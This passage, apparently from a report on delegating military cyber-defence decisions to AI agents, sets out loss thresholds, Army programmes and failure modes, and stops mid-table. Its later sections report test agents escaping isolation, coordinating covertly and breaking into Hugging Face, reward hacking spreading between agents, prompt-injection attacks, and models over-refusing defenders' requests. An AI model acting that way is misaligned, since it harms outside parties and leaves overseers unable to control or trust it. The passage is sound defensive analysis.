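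Frydman and colleagues excluded attackers that adapt because, if the attack stays the same, any change in the result must come from the countermeasure. A contest between two adaptive models would need many repetitions to separate skill from luck. It would also need simulated users, a record of every needless disconnection, and equal computing budgets for both sides. The organisers would have to run the same attackers against a human team and a simple script to show whether autonomy itself helps.

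## Which defensive decisions to delegate

If an agent is wrong about one alert in three, an army could sensibly let it disconnect office laptops but shouldn't let it switch off aircraft in flight. The army therefore has to decide what to delegate action by action, by comparing the harm from a mistake with the harm from a delay.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if a person approves each action before the agent takes it, on the loop if a person watches and can stop actions, and out of the loop if nobody does either. Suppose malware infects a laptop in a brigade headquarters. With a human in the loop, the agent asks a cyber defender whether to disconnect it. With a human on the loop, the agent might announce that it will disconnect the laptop in 60 seconds unless the defender objects. With the human out of the loop, the agent disconnects the laptop, and the defender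 may find out later.

Each term describes how people handle one kind of action, so all three can apply to a single agent. For decades, antivirus programs have quarantined suspicious files without the user's approval, and few people object because restoring a file takes a few clicks. The same program may still require approval before it wipes a disk.

A defender on the loop has little control unless the agent pauses before it acts. If the agent disconnects a laptop within a second, the defender can only reverse the action. Even a 60-second pause may be too short for a defender watching twenty agents.

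### Different autonomy at different stages

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) that designers should choose the degree of automation separately for four functions. In cyber defence, these are collecting data and noticing signs of an intruder, working out what the signs mean, choosing a response, and carrying it out.

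They used a ten-level scale for the choice of a response. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves (human in the loop). At level 6 a person has a limited time to veto the action (human on the loop). At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without consulting or informing anyone.

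An army might automate two defensive actions like this:

| | Quarantining an office laptop | Shutting down a drone's flight computer in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Software | Software |
| Analysing | Agent estimates the chance of an intrusion | Agent estimates the chance of an intrusion |
| Deciding | Agent | Agent suggests, person chooses |
| Acting | Agent | Software, once the person confirms |

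Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to consider first how automation affects its users, including their workload and skills, and then how reliable it is and how harmful its mistakes could be. When mistakes could have serious consequences, they were more cautious about automating decisions than about automating analysis. But they accepted a high level of automation where a person has no time to respond, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor that lowers its control rods automatically when sensors detect a serious problem.

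### When to act without asking

When the link works, the alternative to acting at once is to ask a person and wait for the answer. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *D* the loss from waiting for a human if it is real, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. An agent that acts at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and one that waits has an expected loss of *p* × *D*. Acting at once is therefore better when

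*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

When an agent needlessly quarantines an office laptop, the owner loses a few hours of work. If that loss counts as one unit of harm and waiting lets real malware do 20 units, *C* is 1 and *D* is 20, so the agent should quarantine the laptop whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. Shutting down a drone's flight computer in the air makes the drone fall, so *C* might be 100. If *D* is again 20, the threshold is 100/120, or about 83%.

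An agent that puts the chance of an intrusion at 30% should therefore act on the laptop but not on the drone. For the laptop, the expected loss is 0.7 from acting and 6 from waiting. For the drone, it is 70 from acting and 6 from waiting.

*IRSDA* (2025), a proposal for agents that respond to intrusions in company networks, explains that many existing response systems choose an action according to the threat's severity and type. Severity affects *D*, but an agent that considers only severity will also take drastic action against threats that could safely wait for a person.

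*D* also depends on how quickly people respond. In the breakout-time example, an analyst let 26 more of every 100 intruders leave the first computer than an agent did. If a breakout does 76 units of harm, the analyst's delay adds about 20. If a duty officer's approval stretches the response to 58 minutes, *D* rises to about 58 and the laptop's threshold falls below 2%. An army that speeds up its approvals therefore has less reason to delegate.

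### Undo functions and war

An undo function lowers *C*, because people can reverse a wrong action before it does much harm. War can raise *C*, but it also usually raises *D*, because malware that stops a drone or a supply system can lead to deaths.

| | *C* | *D* | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Office laptop that staff can reconnect quickly | 0.2 | 20 | 1% |
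| Drone's flight computer | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Flight computer with a clean backup that takes over | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Flight computer in a battle, waiting costs five times as much | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Flight computer in a battle, waiting and losing the drone both cost five times as much | 500 | 100 | 83% |

In choosing which defensive decisions to delegate, whether the drone has a backup flight computer matters more than the state of the battle. The computer has to be installed before take-off, so the people who design and buy drones partly determine what a commander can delegate later.

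If war increases the harm from delay and the harm from mistakes by the same factor, the threshold for delegating a decision doesn't change. A commander who gives agents more freedom in wartime therefore has to show, for each action, that delay has become more harmful relative to mistakes. That is plausible for a laptop that plays no part in the fighting but could spread malware to one that does, and less plausible for the server that sends fire missions to the artillery.

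### Where the rule's assumptions fail

The rule assumes that *p* is well calibrated, meaning that 90% of the alerts an agent rates at 90% turn out to be real. If only 60% of them are real, shutting down flight computers in response to such an alert has an expected loss of 40, compared with 12 for waiting. The same error does no harm with laptops, because 60% and 90% are both far above the 5% threshold. Calibration therefore matters most for drastic actions, where an army also has the fewest past cases to check it against.

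The 87% detection rate that Roman reports for PANOPTIC JUNCTION can't substitute for *p*, because almost all of a detector's alerts can still be false when malicious events are rare.

The rule also assumes that the human decides correctly. Suppose the reviewer approves 20% of wrong shutdowns and dismisses 10% of real intrusions, and each dismissed intrusion costs another 200 units. On average, waiting then saves 80 units instead of 100 when the alert is false, and costs 40 units instead of 20 when it is real. The threshold falls from 83% to 80/120, or 67%. An army should therefore delegate more when its reviewers make more mistakes, although training them might be better.

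Finally, the rule assumes that a correct action does no harm, but shutting down an infected flight computer destroys the drone just as surely as shutting down a healthy one. If the human would order the same shutdown, this doesn't affect the comparison, because the army loses the drone either way. But the human might instead land the drone and clean it, for a loss of 5. The loss from acting at once would then be 100 whether or not the alert was real, and the loss from waiting would be at most 25, so the agent should wait even if it is certain the alert is real. The 83% threshold applies only where nobody has a gentler option.

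### The April exercise and the "risk continuum"

The US Army began to discuss such trade-offs publicly in 2026. On 27 April it brought executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, a half-day event that it described as an effort to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence. In the scenario, a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy used AI to launch repeated waves of adapting attacks on Army networks.

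The event was a seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis and then took questions from officers and officials, Breaking Defense reported. No agent defended a network, so the exercise can't show how well agents perform or whether they would have beaten a human team. The participants also included CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. These companies sell automated defences, so they were unlikely to advise the Army to do without them.

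The group discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate fully. Lt. Gen. Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, told reporters afterwards that if AI only augments people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe", Axios reported. Eubank's main conclusion was that the command had to decide how much risk to accept from agents, and staff began work on what the general called a "risk acceptance continuum".

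Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, suggested that the degree of human involvement might vary with the situation, since the Army could have "a different risk appetite" in a conflict than in peacetime. This is the argument that war raises *D*. It is sound, but a continuum that ran only from peace to war would leave out the rise in *C*, so it would need at least one more dimension, for the action in question. The Army does not appear to have published the continuum, so it's unclear whether it includes such a dimension.

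The exercise also produced a list of about 20 possible capabilities, which Pugh's office narrowed to three projects, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. One would extend PANOPTIC JUNCTION from identifying threats to acting on them and add agents that deceive attackers. Another would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its suppliers. The third is Project Griffin.

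### Project Griffin's thresholds, records and undo function

Project Griffin is to produce IRON, which would defend the Army's part of the Department of Defense's network. In a request reproduced in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army asks industry for a system that takes in alerts, separates threats from false positives, and isolates computers or blocks traffic when conditions meet specified thresholds. IRON would therefore automate analysis, decisions and action, while the Army's existing sensors handle detection. It would send commands through existing security tools, such as Microsoft Defender.

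The request calls the system autonomous, but Pugh was more careful. Lawrence reported in August that Pugh expected agents to work alongside a human operator, and thought they might one day respond on their own. Pugh added that autonomous responses raised policy and legal questions. The same software could support either arrangement, because administrators would be able to set, adjust and audit the "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly IRON responds.

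Adjustable thresholds nearly satisfy the rule, provided that each action has its own. IRON's planned actions fall into seven groups, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching. If administrators set a single threshold of 80% for all seven, IRON would leave many laptops connected when it should quarantine them. For 100 alerts that each have a 50% chance of being real, the expected loss is 50 units if IRON acts on all of them immediately and 1,000 if it waits. A single threshold of 5% would avoid the larger loss, but IRON would then need very little evidence to apply patches that crash important servers.

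A number labelled "confidence" isn't necessarily a probability, so the Army would need to check it. Analysts could use the audit trail to collect all the actions that IRON took at 90% confidence and count how many of the alerts were real. But the requested service tickets cover "every action taken", which may leave out alerts that IRON dismisses. The Army would need records of these too, and people to reinvestigate a random sample.

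IRON's undo function greatly lowers *C* for a firewall block, because the block does little harm once it is lifted. It lowers *C* less for a patch that crashes a logistics server during a deployment. Removing the patch does not recover the lost hours, may not recover the lost data, and may reopen the flaw. Somebody must also notice the mistake before it can be undone. A user who loses a connection will complain within minutes, but a blocked sensor feed might go unnoticed for days.

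IRON's "master kill switch" can only stop actions that are still pending, so the Army would have to build in a pause before the most serious ones, as at level 6 of the scale. That pause adds to *D*. Using the switch during a real attack could also stop the right actions along with the wrong ones. It would be most useful when an agent is making the same mistake on many machines at once.

### Task Force Lexington's gradual loosening of limits

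Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build its own agents. The task force had only eight to ten members in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. It took about 45 days to create and train agents that imitate human workflows, and by August the command was using 17 "agentic mission elements". Eubank said the command had avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of cost and partly because of wider governance concerns.

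The command treats an agent much like a new recruit. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, trains to the same standard as people, and goes on a mission with a human watching. If it makes a mistake, people show it the right way and retrain it. Lawrence reported in October that, according to Eubank, the command reduces the agents' guardrails gradually and no agent had "strayed" so far.

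A governance board decides which tasks an agent may continue without human intervention, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). Deciding task by task is sensible because success at one task is weak evidence of competence at another. Sorting thousands of logs correctly, for example, does little to show that an agent can judge when to isolate a server.

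The board also needs many supervised trials before it can rely on a clean record. If an agent makes 300 quarantines without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 1%, but after 30 it could still be as high as 10%. That is easily good enough for common actions with a low threshold, but the command may never collect enough cases of drastic ones outside exercises. Retraining makes this harder, because a retrained agent can perform quite differently, as Rice and colleagues found with KEEP. An agent retrained after a mistake should therefore repeat at least some of its trials.

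### What people still approved in late 2026

In October 2026 Eubank said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", Ceder reported. In August the general had said that people were responsible for all risk and that no agent could yet assume risk on its own behalf. The Army's stated policy was therefore to delegate no decisions to its new agents, though this may not have covered older tools such as antivirus software.

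The policy may be looser in practice than it sounds. Eubank also said in August that humans were "in and on the loop", according to AFCEA. Ceder writes that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily, which is less oversight than approving each action. A daily check may be enough if the agents mostly search for signs of intruders, because detection and analysis rarely disrupt anyone's work. Humans could then approve the few actions that matter.

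The main public change since then is that the Army has chosen who will build the software. In late October, it announced that it had picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for Griffin, in a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). That is a small sum for a network of this size. As of early December, the Army does not seem to have announced any new rules on what agents may do without approval.

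### Reasons to keep approval, and when it becomes a formality

One reason to keep human approval is responsibility. If an agent cuts off a unit that needed help, somebody should have to answer for it, and a person who approved the action is easy to identify. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for communications and networks, told the same August panel that AI should serve "human accountability".

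People also know things about the mission that an agent doesn't. A laptop that looks unimportant on a network map may belong to the officer who is about to coordinate an evacuation. In the terms of the rule, the person knows the true value of *C*, and often of *p*, because they may know about the unusual but harmless activity that caused the alert.

Trust also affects which decisions to delegate. If an agent wrongly disconnects a unit during an operation, the unit may insist on removing the agent and then lack its protection in the next attack. Requiring human approval slows the agent down, but it gives people time to see what the agent gets right and wrong.

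One objection applies to all three reasons: approval becomes a formality when agents work fast. An agent that proposes 200 actions an hour leaves a single reviewer 18 seconds for each, whereas a proper investigation might take ten minutes. A reviewer who relies too much on the agent will be tempted to approve everything. Ceder reported Eubank as saying that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days. If checking the work took a tenth of the effort of doing it, a person would need 12 or 13 days to check what the agent did in two. The remark includes no details of the task or the quality of the work, but it shows how strong the pressure to skim would be.

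A reviewer who approves everything is worse than none. The agent still takes every wrong action, only later, and real intrusions do more damage in the meantime. Suppose instead that a reviewer stops a share *c* of the wrong actions and none of the right ones. Asking is worthwhile only if

*c* × (1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *D*

For a flight computer with an 80% chance of infection, the left side is 20 × *c* and the right side is 16, so review is worth the delay only if the reviewer catches more than 80% of wrong shutdowns. For the office laptop with the same chance of infection, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth the delay.

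This weakens the argument from responsibility. It isn't fair to blame an analyst for an approval given in 18 seconds with no knowledge of the mission, whereas the commander who set the agent's thresholds had time, advice and authority. Delegation need not remove responsibility if the commander's choice of thresholds is on record. The arguments from mission knowledge and trust are stronger, but only when reviewers have that knowledge and the time to use it.

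### A hospital supply server under attack

A military hospital might use a server to track its blood, drugs and surgical equipment. The Cyber Protection Team in Hull's account practised defending systems like this. At 02:10 an account on the server starts changing hundreds of files and sending data to an address it has never contacted. A cyber defence agent puts the chance of an attack at 70%. It can block the address, or it can disconnect the whole server and leave staff to order supplies by telephone. The figures below for the harm from each choice are invented, but they show how much the right choice depends on what is happening in the hospital.

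| | *C* | *D* | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, block the address | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Quiet night, disconnect the server | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Mass casualties, block the address | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Mass casualties, disconnect the server | 200 | 60 | 77% |

On a quiet night, the agent should block the address and disconnect the server without asking. If helicopters are bringing in dozens of wounded, it should still block the address at once but ask before disconnecting the server.

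Whom the agent asks makes a large difference. An analyst at a distant base sees the same data as the agent and has perhaps forty other alerts to handle. Asking that analyst would be worth the delay only if they caught more than 70% of wrong disconnections (0.7 × 60 divided by 0.3 × 200), which seems unlikely for someone who can only read the agent's summary. The hospital's supply officer might immediately recognise the address as that of an emergency blood supplier the hospital signed up at midnight, and the changed files as the new stock list. The officer would then also have the agent unblock the address.

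A quick, reversible action by the agent, such as blocking the address, can also give the officer time for a real decision. If the block halves the damage that a real attacker can do during the review, *D* for the disconnection falls from 60 to 30, and the officer has to catch only 35% of wrong disconnections for the review to be worthwhile.

The officer may also find a better option than disconnecting the server immediately. Disconnecting it cuts off the wards even if the attack is real, so the officer might keep it running for ten minutes while staff print the blood inventory. An agent could do this too if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

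The hospital commander should therefore decide in advance who may approve a disconnection during a mass-casualty event, how long the agent should wait for an answer, and what it should do if none comes. The agent also needs a signal that such an event has begun. Staff busy with the wounded may forget to change a setting, so a link to the hospital's admissions system would be more reliable, as long as the intruder hasn't reached that system too.

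## When defending agents fail, are deceived or fail together

A fault in security software can disable the computer it protects, an enemy can deliberately cause an agent to make mistakes, and a thousand copies of one agent can all go wrong at once. The hospital example covers only accidental mistakes that happen one at a time.

### When the defence does more damage than the attack

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike hit 8.5 million Windows computers, as Doan and Day reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

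CrowdStrike's EDR program compares activity on a computer with detection rules, which the company sends out often so that customers can detect new attacks quickly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February the company added a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no failures at first, because every rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read a 21st value. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value in that field. The program tried to read it, went past the end of its list in memory and failed. Part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed.

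CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value in the 21st field. The company had written its rule-checking software on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. It also did not try the new rule on a small group of customers first.

The crashes came from a faulty update, not from an agent wrongly judging that the computers were infected. The update would have crashed them whatever was happening on the network, and engineers could find the error in the code and correct it. An agent that shuts down a healthy server may contain no such error. It may work exactly as its developers intended and still be wrong, perhaps only when several unusual things happen together.

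*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* measured how much harm bad decisions can do. The researchers attacked a test network of 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time while simulated employees worked on it. A defender could switch a machine off or cut its links to other parts of the network. Each machine had a cost for every step the attacker controlled it and another for every step it was unavailable. The table gives average costs against an attacker that headed straight for the payroll server.

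| Defender | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defender's own actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Script that acts on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People with experience in log analysis | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

The trained agent halved the losses from the attack, but its own actions caused eight times the losses that the attack still did. Most of the trouble came from false alerts raised by the simulated employees' ordinary work. Training the agent with some false alerts more than halved the total losses, but they were still higher than if it had done nothing.

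That ranking depends on how much each kind of harm counts. If the harm from the attack counted about 3.4 times as much, the best agent would score the same as doing nothing. Against a second attacker, which explored the network more widely, doing nothing led to a penalty of 10,875, compared with 8,597 for the same agent. The human defenders again did best, with 2,875, but only five people took part in the whole experiment.

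The usual remedy is staged release, which CrowdStrike has since adopted for its rules. A new rule goes to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups, with a pause after each stage to check for crashes or a surge in false positives. An hour on a few hundred computers would probably have exposed the July fault. Rare bad decisions are harder to catch this way. If an agent wrongly shuts down a computer once in every 10,000 days of operation, a ten-day trial on 100 computers has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but a fleet of 10,000 will have about one wrongful shutdown a day.

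Staged release also takes time. Attackers often exploit a flaw within two days of its public demonstration, so a release that takes that long would leave many computers without the new rule when attacks begin.

### How an enemy can provoke the damage

An enemy who can't break into a server may still be able to trick an agent into shutting it down. A playbook that locks any account after ten wrong passwords lets anyone lock out a commander by entering ten wrong passwords. An agent that considers more evidence is harder to fool, but some of that evidence still comes from computers the enemy can reach.

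*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an intruder who controls part of the network and can exploit gaps in monitoring to trick the defence into taking the wrong countermeasures. The intruder can also alter some of the old logs from which the defence learns which events normally cause which others.

In the Swedish test, an attacker had a similar effect without intending to. With no employees on the network, the disruption from the script's own actions scored 3,790 against the focused attacker and 10,242 against the exploring one, while the harm from the attack itself rose only from 931 to 1,344. Some of the extra disruption was justified, since the exploring attacker went after more machines, but the researchers think this attacker also set off alerts by scanning office computers it could not capture. The scans came from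 a machine outside the defender's control, so the defender could do little except block connections to its own computers. An enemy who set out to provoke this disruption could presumably cause more of it.

There seems to be no well-documented case of an enemy tricking a military agent into quarantining healthy machines, but the danger follows from the delegation rule. If an agent quarantines a laptop whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 5%, an enemy can trigger a quarantine by making a healthy laptop look slightly suspicious. Five hundred needless quarantines on the morning of an offensive could stop a headquarters from working.

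Forged alerts also spoil the agent's calibration. Suppose that in an ordinary week the agent receives 100 alerts of some type, and 50 are real. If an enemy adds 900 forged ones, only 5% are real, but the agent will go on treating each one as 50% likely to be real until somebody corrects it.

One remedy is to limit how many machines an agent may isolate in an hour without asking a person. With a limit of ten in a headquarters of 200 laptops, forged evidence can disconnect at most 5% of them before a person checks. But if real malware infects 40 laptops in that hour, 30 stay connected until somebody responds. An enemy who knows about the limit could also use it up with forged alerts before starting the real attack, so the agent should at least call a person as soon as it reaches the limit.

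### Instructions hidden in data

An intruder who controls the agent doesn't need to provoke it. They may gain control of an agent built on a language model through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, in the hope that the agent will follow them.

This works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. Dotterrer and colleagues contrast this with ordinary computers, whose hardware separates programs from data, and conclude that a model has no principled way to tell a command from text it should only process. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure "instruction boundary collapse". A defending agent is especially exposed because it has to read what intruders leave behind, including file names, log entries and malware.

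Defences against prompt injection have improved a great deal. In Anthropic's tests of its model Opus 5, no injection succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

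Dotterrer and colleagues cite less reassuring evidence from a 2025 paper, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 published defences, with success rates above 90%, by adapting their attacks to each one. Those defences are older than Opus 5, but a state would adapt its attacks too. A state that captured a robot with the agent on board could practise its attacks for as long as it liked.

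Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant, built on Opus 4.6, that resisted 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. Willison would still not use such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. If 6,000 attempts fail, the success rate of similar attempts is probably below 0.05%, but the next attacker's attempts may differ.

The main remedy is to give the agent narrow permissions, so that an intruder who controls it gains little. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) reports two of Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, attackers failed even after 200 attempts. When the model could operate a graphical interface and reach more, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. WorkOS attributes the difference to the actions available to the model. But a model that works through a graphical interface also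 reads different material, so permissions may not explain all of the difference.

An army could use separate programs to read logs and to act on them. An agent reads the logs but can't change anything. It sends a short form giving the suspected machine, the proposed action and the probability of an intrusion. A simple program then carries out the action only if it is on the list of actions allowed for that machine. An instruction injected into the logs might still cause a needless quarantine, but it couldn't delete a vehicle's software. It could also make the agent dismiss a real alert, which restricting actions doesn't prevent.

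An agent limited to a short list of actions can't repair unforeseen damage on a vehicle that is cut off from its defenders. NATO's design gives the agent administrator rights because it may have to make such repairs. Strict formats can also cause failures, as they did when reports in the PocketAgents trials were badly formatted. The US Army wants both safety and broad powers from Project Griffin. Wayne Sok, its product manager for defensive cyber, told companies that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed", Lawrence reported.

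### A thousand agents with the same fault

Suppose an army has 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. If their faults are independent, the army loses one agent a day on average, and the chance of losing more than five on the same day is about 0.06%. If all the agents instead fail together because of a shared fault that has a 0.1% chance of striking each day, the average loss is still one a day, but the army has a 31% chance of losing all 1,000 on the same day at least once in a year.

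Most real cases lie between these two. If *n* is the number of agents, *p* the chance that one fails and ρ the correlation between any two failures, the variance of the number that fail is

variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

The square root of this, the standard deviation, measures how far a typical day differs from the average. It is about 1 agent when ρ is 0, 3.3 when ρ is 0.01, and 32 when ρ is 1. Tests of single agents can't reveal this spread, because they measure *p* and not ρ.

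Agents with different designs are less likely to fail together. The CrowdStrike crash did not affect computers running Linux or macOS, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, so an organisation with half its servers on Linux would have kept that half running. If an army divides its 1,000 agents equally between two unrelated designs, the daily chance of losing all of them falls from 0.1% to one in a million. The chance of losing at least half rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, because either design can now fail.

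As with fleets of robots, variety means more software to test and update. It helps only if the designs really differ, and two companies may build their agents on the same language model.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also fail together because they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and report a task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

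Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, or they may learn from the record a method that passes the test. The second explanation would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

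Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. In a separate test, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it had.

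These experiments do not show that defending agents will behave this way. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also did not always last. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem.

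They do show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will break rules in a group. Defending agents may well share a record of closed alerts. Suppose the system counts an alert as resolved once it stops recurring, and one agent finds that it can stop an alert by switching off the sensor. If the record marks the case as resolved, other agents may copy the method, and the network will look quiet because its sensors are off. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after hidden tests. Here that would mean checking closed cases with staged intrusions, which takes time and people.

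A similar case arose without a planted cheat. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 problems. After they had solved 37, one agent found a way to deceive the automatic grader. The method spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get credit for the other 34.

### The Hugging Face incident

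In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An army that runs many agents on one network could face the same problems, although the agents in this case were attacking rather than defending.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of the damage. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But in May, during training, one left a note for others in a shared service that supplied software, and agents began to use the service as a message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. After an outage in July, the people who rebuilt the service did not know about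 the message board and accidentally wiped it. By 8 July the agents had made another.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents began searching for the answers on other companies' systems. Over the next few days they broke into dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Most already had the answers they needed, but they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them and continued for no benefit.

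One agent noted that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. The weakness resembles prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another agent. Some agents refused to take part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it isn't clear how strongly the behaviour spread, because agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

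Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

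OpenAI then paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now isolates its test environments more strictly and monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said its first controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

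Two US representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July that named the incident as an example. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the bill would require companies to report only events outside structured testing, so it might not have covered this one. Sok called the incident a "reality check" for the Army and said that nobody had intended it, whereas an adversary's agents would do such damage on purpose.

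NATO's design relies on agents that consult their neighbours when they lose contact with a command post, and in Vaid's experiments, messages from honest agents were among the best protections. An army would therefore do better to restrict what agents can ask of one another than to stop them from communicating except where their work requires it. A neighbour could send a warning, for example, but not authorise an action.

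### When people have to take over

If agents fail together, people have to do the agents' work until somebody repairs them. After the CrowdStrike update, staff had to fix each computer by hand unless they could automate the process, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Fixing 8.5 million computers by hand at ten minutes each would take about 1.4 million hours. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again ten days after the update. Staff can't walk up to a robot near enemy lines to repair it, so an army might have to do without it for longer.

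People may also need a second AI model. To analyse the attack, Hugging Face's staff first submitted the intruder's commands to commercial models, but the models' safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

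When a model refuses an agent's request, there may be nobody to make that switch. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 34.3% of defenders' requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of requests to harden a system. A person can rephrase the request, but an agent might leave the computer exposed and report that it has finished.

An army that adopted agents because it had too few people can't easily fall back on manual defence when they fail. The few analysts on duty can't investigate every alert, but the army can make their task more manageable by deciding beforehand which systems to disconnect. For example, it could disconnect payroll so that the analysts can focus on protecting the systems that manage a hospital's blood supplies.

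## From defence to attack: authority, law and escalation

An army can disconnect its own payroll server without outside permission. If it disables a server that an intruder is using to direct an attack, it interferes with somebody else's property, often in another country. Nearly identical software may do both jobs, but the second requires different authority, falls under different law and could start or widen a conflict.

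### Where US doctrine draws the line

US doctrine separates two kinds of defensive cyber operation by where they take effect. Internal defensive measures take effect inside the network that a force is defending. Response actions take effect outside it, "without the permission of the owner of the affected system", according to the 2018 edition of the Department of Defense's *JP 3-12*, its manual on cyberspace operations. (A newer edition dates from December 2022.)

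Suppose malware on a brigade's laptop takes its orders from a server elsewhere. A cyber defence agent might respond in four ways.

| Response | Where it takes effect | US category | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the malware | The brigade's laptop | Internal measure | Standing order |
| Let the intruder find a fake movement plan | The brigade's network | Internal measure | Standing order |
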